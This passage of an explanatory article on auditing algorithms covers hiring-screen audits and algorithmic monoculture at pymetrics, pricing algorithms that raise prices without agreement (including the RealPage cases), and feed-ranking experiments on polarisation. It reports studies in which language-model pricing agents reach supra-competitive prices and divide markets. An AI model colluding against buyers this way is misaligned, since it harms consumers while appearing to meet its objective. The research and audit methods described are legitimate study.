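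pymetrics' results would have looked good in an audit of this kind. Among the eight combinations of sex and race in the study, Asian women had the lowest pooled recommendation rate, 51.9 percent, and White men and White women had the highest, at about 58.3 percent. The lowest ratio would have been 0.89. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position instead.

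The test for scoring software compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it is also a poor guide to who gets an interview when an employer interviews only the top 5 percent. Two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5 percent.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Many didn't explain how they had pooled data, and many of the tools could have violated the four-fifths rule once the researchers allowed for applicants of unknown race or sex. An earlier search by Wright and colleagues had found 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of them above 0.8. These figures are weak evidence that hiring software in New York is fair, because pooling and missing data can conceal so much.

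Published audits may also be unrepresentative. Gerchick and colleagues found them for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The law covers software only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their software qualifies, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

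### Rejection by every employer

Impact ratios count applications, so even a per-position audit can't show what happens to one person who applies to several employers. Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether pymetrics' models kept rejecting the same people. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Critics of monoculture fear that a person whom one algorithm misjudges will be rejected everywhere they apply.

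More than 500,000 people in the data applied to at least two positions. Among those who applied to four, 10 percent got no recommendation from any. A rough way to judge this figure is to assume that each position rejects 41.8 percent of applicants and decides independently of the others. The chance of four rejections is then

0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. About 36,000 people applied to exactly four positions, so independent decisions would have rejected roughly 1,100 of them everywhere, compared with about 3,600 in reality.

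This shortcut can mislead because some positions are much stricter than others. Suppose half of these applicants apply to four positions that each reject 20 percent of people, and the other half apply to four that each reject 63.6 percent. The average rejection rate is still 41.8 percent, but independent decisions would now reject about 8 percent of people from all four positions, nearly all of them in the second half.

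The paper's own baseline avoids this error by using the rejection rate of each position. For a person who applied to k positions with rejection rates q₁ to qₖ, the chance of rejection by all of them is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

and the baseline is the average of this product over everyone who made k applications. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined, by far more than chance would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, though that is only about 20 people.

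Pymetrics's design makes some repetition inevitable. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and the company reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against an applicant for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one employer used. Someone who applies to two employers with the same model gets the same score twice. But few people in the data had done so, so most of the excess must come from models that are similar but not identical.

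### What the independence baseline can show

Decisions can be correlated for good reasons. Two careful interviewers working independently will both tend to reject a candidate unsuited to the work. The researchers had no outside measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

Between 2019 and 2021, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications with fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones led to a callback. Bommasani and colleagues used this experiment as a comparison, treating résumés with the same name and other key characteristics as one applicant. Of the applicants with two applications, 58.2 percent heard from neither company, against 57.7 percent expected if the companies had decided independently. Of those with four, 28.9 percent heard from none,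 against 33.3 percent expected. Across the whole dataset, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

The researchers take this as a sign that the excess in pymetrics' data may be specific to centralised screening. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that lead separate employers to agree about real people. Their data confirm that the baseline works when candidates are alike, but an auditor would need to know how often 108 separate employers would all reject the same real applicant, which the study didn't measure.

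The researchers' simulation tests more directly whether some people have no chance of being recommended. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Because the company's systems had changed, only 939 applicants had usable results. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11 percent. The models don't amount to a blacklist, and many people rejected by every employer they applied to could have passed another employer's screen.

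Because nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, the researchers also tried a more realistic version, drawing models at random from a smaller set for each person. This set contained only models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced, an average of 145. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Getting a job offer would take more applications, since a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

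### The defence of shared algorithms

More rejections do not necessarily mean more unemployment. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cy. If both use a ranking that puts Ana first, Ben second and Cy third, the first firm hires Ana and the second hires Ben, even though both firms ranked him below Ana. Separate rankings might leave a different person without a job, but still only one.

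Sharing a ranking also doesn't make any particular person more likely to miss out if the rankings are random. Cy has a one in three chance of ending up jobless either way, because Cy comes last in two of the six possible shared rankings and misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations of two separate rankings.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers higher unemployment from the 10 percent figure. pymetrics' fixed threshold of 0.5 determines how many people a recruiter might consider, but not how many jobs exist. The study has no data on hires, so it can't show whether people the models repeatedly rejected were out of work longer. Hedden and Raghavan go further and argue that getting past a screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, although they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

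They are less convincing when they doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm would respond to recent performance and new qualifications. But pymetrics' models score behaviour in games and reuse the results for 330 days, so an applicant who earns a new qualification in that time gets no credit for it from the screen.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing one algorithm could make it either more or less likely that a whole racial group is shut out. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while separate ones might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but separate ones could by accident. Neither case tells us which effect to expect from pymetrics' models, which are somewhere in between. The per-position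 findings don't depend on the answer, because recommending too few Black applicants for a job is a problem for those applicants however many vendors there are.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that employers lose information when they all consult the same source. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, each of two firms does better with a shared algorithm than with its own less accurate judgement, whatever the other firm does. Yet the firms can hire better people on average if both rely on their own judgement, because their mistakes are then independent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on this loss in a more general version of the model. When each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would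 achieve.

They call this reassuring, but a loss of up to half would be enormous for an employer. The proof also assumes that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as sources become biased and disappears if the bias is unlimited.

Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm helps auditors, because bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of many. Bommasani and colleagues could follow individuals across 156 employers only because a single vendor, pymetrics, held all the records. The company provided them voluntarily, with no right to veto the findings, and the researchers worry that the results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

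## Pricing algorithms that each serve one seller

Algorithms that each do their own job well can still cause harm through the way they respond to each other. Pricing software is a well-studied example. A petrol station or landlord uses it to raise its own profit, which is the written objective. Competition law is meant to keep sellers setting their prices independently, so that rivalry keeps prices down. If all the sellers in a market earn more because they all charge more, every algorithm has met its objective and buyers are worse off.

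### How prices can rise without an agreement

Economists call prices competitive when no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. Sellers that compete repeatedly also have to consider how their rivals will respond. Suppose two sellers each earn $100 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn $150 for a day, but if the rival responded with five days of low prices, both would earn only $60 on each of those days. The first seller would gain $50 and then lose $200, so each seller keeps its price high without talking to the other.

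This is usually legal in the United States, where courts look for an express agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes one judge's explanation that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would discover such strategies by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated values. In their main simulation, two sellers chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations with 15 choices in each, or 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging a given price in a given situation. After every round, the algorithm updates the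 entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on the future, 0.95. Suppose a price cut has an old value of 100, earns 8 today and starts a price war in which the best entry is worth 90. Its new value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90), or about 99. If keeping the price high also has an old value of 100, and earns only 5 today but leads to a situation where the best entry is worth 100, its value stays at 100. The algorithm becomes less likely to repeat the cut because its value fell, even though it earned more that day.

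At first the algorithms chose prices at random, but they did so less and less often. They exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale from 0 percent, for competitive profits, to 100 percent, for monopoly profits. Across 1,000 runs, two sellers reached an average of 85 percent. Three sellers reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent.

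The economists tested whether profits were high because the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete. When they removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, so that they could not punish a price cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. The economists also took pairs that had settled on high prices and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. When the price had been 1.78, the rival then cut its own to about 1.54. Prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the total profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

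Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a 2022 paper by den Boer and colleagues, who examined the same algorithm in detail and found insufficient evidence that this happens systematically. The forced price cuts show that punishment kept prices high in these runs, but not how common that would be with other algorithms or in more complicated markets.

### The time needed to learn

The algorithms also learned slowly, needing an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down with mid-range settings. At five minutes a round, that is about eight years, and during the first year each seller would often charge real customers random prices.

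Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise long before the algorithms settled, and that firms could first train their software in a simulated market. They tested whether such training would carry over by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so most of the cooperation depended on the particular partner. The gain then recovered almost to its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The objection remains strong against Q-learning in ordinary shops, but is weaker against software that needs no such training.

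*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that pricing agents built on language models don't need the long training that limited earlier agents, and can work in many settings from plain-language instructions. In the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), such agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. The current version of the paper, from August 2026, attributes part of the effect to the agents avoiding price wars, and reports similar results in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between themselves.

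Fish and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected prices. An auditor who searched a seller's instructions for an order to collude could therefore find nothing wrong while the agent kept prices high. The experiments used simulated markets, so they show what the agents can do but not how much more buyers already pay because of the agents.

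### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the software's effect on stations' margins. They didn't know which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Most of these changes came around 2017.

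Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might buy it when it already expects its margins to change. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a central decision should depend less on conditions around any one station.

Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations that had competitors. Where two stations competed, Assad and colleagues found an increase only if both had adopted. In markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, the increase was 30 percent, according to MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the researchers. The percentage applies to the margin, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would rise to 13 cents.

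The stations without competitors are a useful comparison because software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too. An audit of one station's software would probably have missed the problem, because the effect of adopting it depended on what its competitor was using. The study's weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption and couldn't inspect the software. They can't tell whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, or kept prices up in some other way.

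### Rental software in the United States

The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords, so it is more like pymetrics' shared hiring screen than separate algorithms that never exchange data. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which management companies used pricing software. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software.

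Rent-setting software can raise rents by helping each landlord react faster to demand, or by recommending the rents that would maximise the landlords' combined profit. In a boom, either would raise rents and leave more apartments empty. In a recession, faster reactions would lower rents, because landlords would cut them sooner, while maximising combined profit would raise them. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The lower rents between 2008 and 2010 show that faster reactions were part of the software's effect.

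Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more neighbours used the same product, rents were higher and occupancy was lower. If the software only made landlords react faster, rents and occupancy should have risen or fallen together as more buildings adopted it. Neighbours' use of a competing product made no significant difference. Costs that rose for all of a product's users at once could produce the same pattern, so the economists also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then calculated the rents that would maximise each landlord's own profits and the rents that would maximise the combined profits of everyone using the same product. RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO, the other main product, in 2017. Before the purchase, the rents based on combined profits fitted the data better for each product. The test for the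 merged company was inconclusive.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent for about 4.2 million apartments in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, but $25 × 12 months × 4.2 million apartments is $1.26 billion. Both totals are well below the White House's estimate of $3.8 billion for 2023, which Williams (2025) reports in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*.

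The effect may be modest because apartment buildings are nearly full, according to an explanation published by PYMNTS. A full building can't take in tenants who leave a rival after a rent increase, so landlords already compete less and gain less from coordinating. Pooling data may also change rents without collusion, by giving landlords more information about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate this effect from that of collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, which is still a preliminary draft.

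### RealPage in court

The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and reached a settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases, changes it said it had already made or planned. The settlement also includes three years of outside monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). ProPublica reports that it also ends the market surveys RealPage used to gather such data. Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026. North Carolina's own case against the company was still active then, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent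 pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters have sued separately in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026, the court gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers will pay $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing, that the court has not ruled on the allegations, and that the claims against RealPage itself continue. Payments to renters will reflect estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month, so even the low end is above Calder-Wang and Kim's average of $25.

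The size of the effect matters in this case because the court applied the rule of reason, a test of an arrangement's effect on competition. US courts use it for less clear-cut arrangements, but treat plain price-fixing as illegal whatever its results. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court chose the rule of reason for RealPage partly because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and did not leave every decision to the software.

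The federal settlement restricts what data the software can use but does not control the resulting rents. A monitor can run a compliance audit to check that RealPage has stopped using confidential data, but someone would still have to measure rents to find out whether renters are better off. Restrictions on data would also not affect algorithms like those in the simulations, which saw only each other's public prices. San Francisco has gone further and banned algorithms from rent-setting altogether, according to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025). A ban removes the coordination, but it also removes the faster rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found during the recession.

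### Testing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a way to audit prices without proof of an agreement or access to the software's code. The auditor uses a seller's records to calculate the seller's regret, the extra profit it could have made with a different pricing rule if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

Suppose a product costs the seller $6. At a price of $10, the seller sells 50 units and earns (10 − 6) × 50 = $200. At $9, it would have sold 80 units and earned (9 − 6) × 80 = $240. The regret, or profit missed by not charging the better price, is $40. A seller that competes for every sale would soon find the better price, so if the regret persists over thousands of rounds, the seller may be keeping its price at $10 because a cut would start a price war. The calculation ignores retaliation, so a seller that holds back for this reason will show regret.

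Over T rounds, the formula is

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that a price p would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, for example "charge 9 whenever you charged 10". This version is called calibrated regret. A test that is easier to pass compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout.

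Hartline, Long and Zhang show with an example why the easier test isn't enough. One seller charges everyone 0.66. Its rival can recognise customers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 but matches the first seller's 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned the rival more, because charging everyone the same would lose the benefit of treating the two groups differently. But the rival would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret reveals this.

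The auditor also needs to know how many units would have sold at prices the seller didn't charge. Under the proposed solution, the software occasionally tries other prices at random and records how likely each one was. If it charges $9 in 5 percent of rounds, the auditor counts the profit from each of those rounds 20 times to estimate what $9 would have earned overall. The 2025 version of the test also covers sellers that never try some prices. The auditor assumes the highest regret that the records allow, so a seller can't pass by leaving out information.

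The test's main weakness is that the auditor usually knows only a plausible range for the seller's cost, and the seller passes if any cost in that range gives it low regret. In the example above, $10 is a better price than $9 if the cost is above $7.33. A seller whose true cost is $6 would therefore pass if the auditor thought $7.50 was plausible. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning algorithms that charged too much failed the test when the auditor's cost range was narrow but passed when it was wide. They suggest investigating costs in the industry, and note that outside vendors could be required to log the costs their clients enter.

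The test also needs a lot of data, and a seller that is merely bad at pricing will fail it. Hartline and colleagues accept failing such sellers because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. Calvano and colleagues suggest instead that authorities demand the algorithms and test them in a simulated market, where auditors could force a price cut and watch the response. But software can behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed, and using records from real sales avoids that problem.

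### When one seller passes and prices stay high

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that one seller can pass a regret test while buyers pay close to the monopoly price. In their simplest market, production costs nothing, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Competition should push the price close to zero. One seller uses an algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, whatever its rival charges.

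Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the first charges p, it gets the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. Its algorithm learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The second seller gets the sale in the half of rounds when its price is below 0.5. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 on average. The researchers calculated that the average price rises to about 0.74 when the second seller uses the distribution best for it.

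The first seller has no regret, because no other price would have earned it more against this rival. The second seller has high regret, because charging just under 0.5 every time would have earned it nearly 0.5 per round instead of 0.125 if the first seller's price had stayed the same. But the first seller's algorithm would soon have learned to undercut that price. If the second seller uses the best distribution and the first keeps its calibrated regret low, neither can gain much in the long run by switching algorithms. Neither threatens the other, since the second seller never reacts to anything.

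Jason Hartline argues in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) that this result should not be called "collusion", because collusion takes at least two parties and only the second seller is failing to compete. That distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but buyers pay the same price either way. Hartline also accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that is manipulating the market from one that is careless about its prices, and concludes that the rules must cover both.

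An auditor therefore learns very little about the market price from one seller's pass. If every seller has low calibrated regret at its true cost, prices have to be competitive, so the auditor needs to test them all. The easier test can miss high prices even when every seller takes it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang constructed a market in which both sellers pass that test and still charge too much for a substantial share of the time. Exempting small sellers, or those that don't use software, would also be risky, because a single exempt seller could keep prices high for everyone.

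## Field experiments on social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media companies judge their feed-ranking software mainly by engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. They sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. In theory, people also engage more with posts they value, so ranking by engagement should show them those posts, which most users would recognise as the purpose of a feed. Researchers have tested this theory by asking users what they want to see. They have also measured how feeds change people's feelings about political opponents, a harm to society that can't be measured by engagement, even if every user enjoys the feed.

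### How predictions become a ranking

When someone opens a feed, the software predicts how that person would respond to each available post. In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten kinds of response, such as reposting, replying or staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The software multiplies the probability of each response by a weight and adds the results:

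score = Σ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of response k, and wₖ is its weight. Posts with the highest scores appear first.

The weights a feed gives to predicted likes and replies can decide which post ranks higher. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X counts a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27. A holiday photo with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A political insult with a 3 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.03 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.57. The insult ranks above the photo, even if the user would reply only to object to it.

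Economists use "revealed preferences" for what people choose and "stated preferences" for what they say they want. They usually trust choices more, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think researchers want to hear. The argument for surveys is that people scroll quickly and react by habit, so a click may not reflect what they would choose if they stopped to think.

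Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They interviewed 20 people and left out four survey respondents who showed no gap, so the study is better evidence of how people explain the gap than of how common it is.

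Many platforms already ask users questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the answers in their rankings. But people click far more often than they answer surveys, so the rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

### The audit of Twitter

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets by accounts the person followed. They used this chronological feed for comparison because it already reflects people's choice of accounts, so a difference between the feeds shows what the ranking adds.

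Participants rated the tweets from both feeds, about twenty in all, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one.

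| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
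| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows show why auditors need to choose an outside measure carefully. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's selection to the chronological feed's, so an audit that used only the overall rating would have passed the ranking. People preferred the chronological feed's selection only for political tweets. As with pymetrics' pooled hiring figures, the average was good even though one part of the system failed.

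The pattern was similar when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' content, so the result doesn't depend entirely on readers' own political biases. A separate audit by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, also found that Twitter's ranking favoured emotional tweets. For the 51 far-left participants, tweets from far-left accounts they followed were amplified by about 22 percent, although with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 43 percent.

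Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing, from the roughly twenty tweets, the ten each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences are therefore a reasonable measure of whether a feed serves its users, but a poor measure of whether it reduces political hostility. Breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favor of the less hostile one gave better results, though twenty tweets are far fewer than a platform can choose from.

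Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with people's broader values, such as caring, tradition and security. They surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. This correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

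The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values, but Democrats' replies were slightly at odds with them. If people reply to posts they dislike, and the ranking treats each reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show them more such posts. This would fit the heavy weight that the ranking gives replies, but the evidence is thin. The team had 961 labelled responses from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 percent of responses, which suggests only about 65 replies.

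### Experiments on feelings and opinions

Milli and colleagues measured immediate reactions to single tweets. To look for longer-lasting effects, other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks or months and measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. They usually ask participants to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

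During the 2020 US election, academics ran several experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. They reduced the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own political leaning to 36.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. They found no measurable effect on affective polarisation or seven other measures of political attitudes. Another of the experiments gave people a chronological feed. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but did not detectably change their polarisation or opinions.

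Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* without a platform's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension moved posts expressing at least four of these. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that they chose not to remove posts because they were concerned about censorship.

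The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. This group ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group. For another group, the extension inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent and cooled feelings towards the other party by 2.48 degrees.

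The opposite results in the two groups are good evidence that hostile posts cause hostility. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees of cooling. While people were scrolling, anger fell in one group and rose in the other by about 5 points out of 100, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions when they surveyed people the day after the experiment.

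In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning users to the engagement feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Switching from the chronological feed to the engagement feed moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33 to 41 percent. Switching from the engagement feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation.

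*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest range of alternatives. It compared five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people. One ranking added news from reliable outlets with varied politics. Others favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

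Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X suggests that a less divisive feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

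The polarisation result is statistically significant, but it is one of ten main outcomes. Even if the new rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction, which supports the result, but less than it seems to because the rankings share a control group. If that group happened to become unusually polarised, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation.

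Stray and colleagues also call their 1.5 degrees similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people cooling towards their own party, so they warmed towards the other party by less than 1.5 degrees.

### Why the results differ

The null result on Facebook is compatible with the small effect that Stray and colleagues found. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times as large as 0.027. A simple experiment with two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

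n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Detecting an effect of 0.12 requires about 1,100 people per group, while 0.027 requires about 21,500. Comparing people with their own earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of people needed, but dropouts and tests of many outcomes increase it.

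The experiments also changed very different amounts of political content. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and a little over half of them came from like-minded sources. Cutting those like-minded political posts by a third would change roughly one post in 80. A like-minded friend's holiday photos also counted as like-minded content, so much of the change on Facebook involved nonpolitical posts. On X, Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. Hostile political posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw, and the extension moved nearly all of them out of sight.

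Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason why turning off a ranking might have no effect. People who started using X's engagement feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 60 percent more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched to the engagement feed. People who had switched would still follow those activists if the ranking were later turned off.

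This asymmetry affects which comparison an auditor should use. Switching a ranking off estimates what would happen from now on without it, while an auditor may need to know what would have happened if the platform had never introduced it. The evidence for the asymmetry is limited because only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. Reweighting the data to match the two groups on age, education and other characteristics didn't change the result, but people who refuse a default may also differ in ways that surveys don't record.

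It is harder to explain why X's ranking changed opinions but not affective polarisation. Views on a current event may change more easily than feelings about a party. X's ranking also mixes hostile posts with a lot of entertainment, whereas Piccardi and colleagues isolated the hostile posts. Their experiment shows how such posts affect people, but not how much hostility X's ranking has caused compared with a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues tested that more directly and found no sign of an effect.

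### What randomising individuals leaves out

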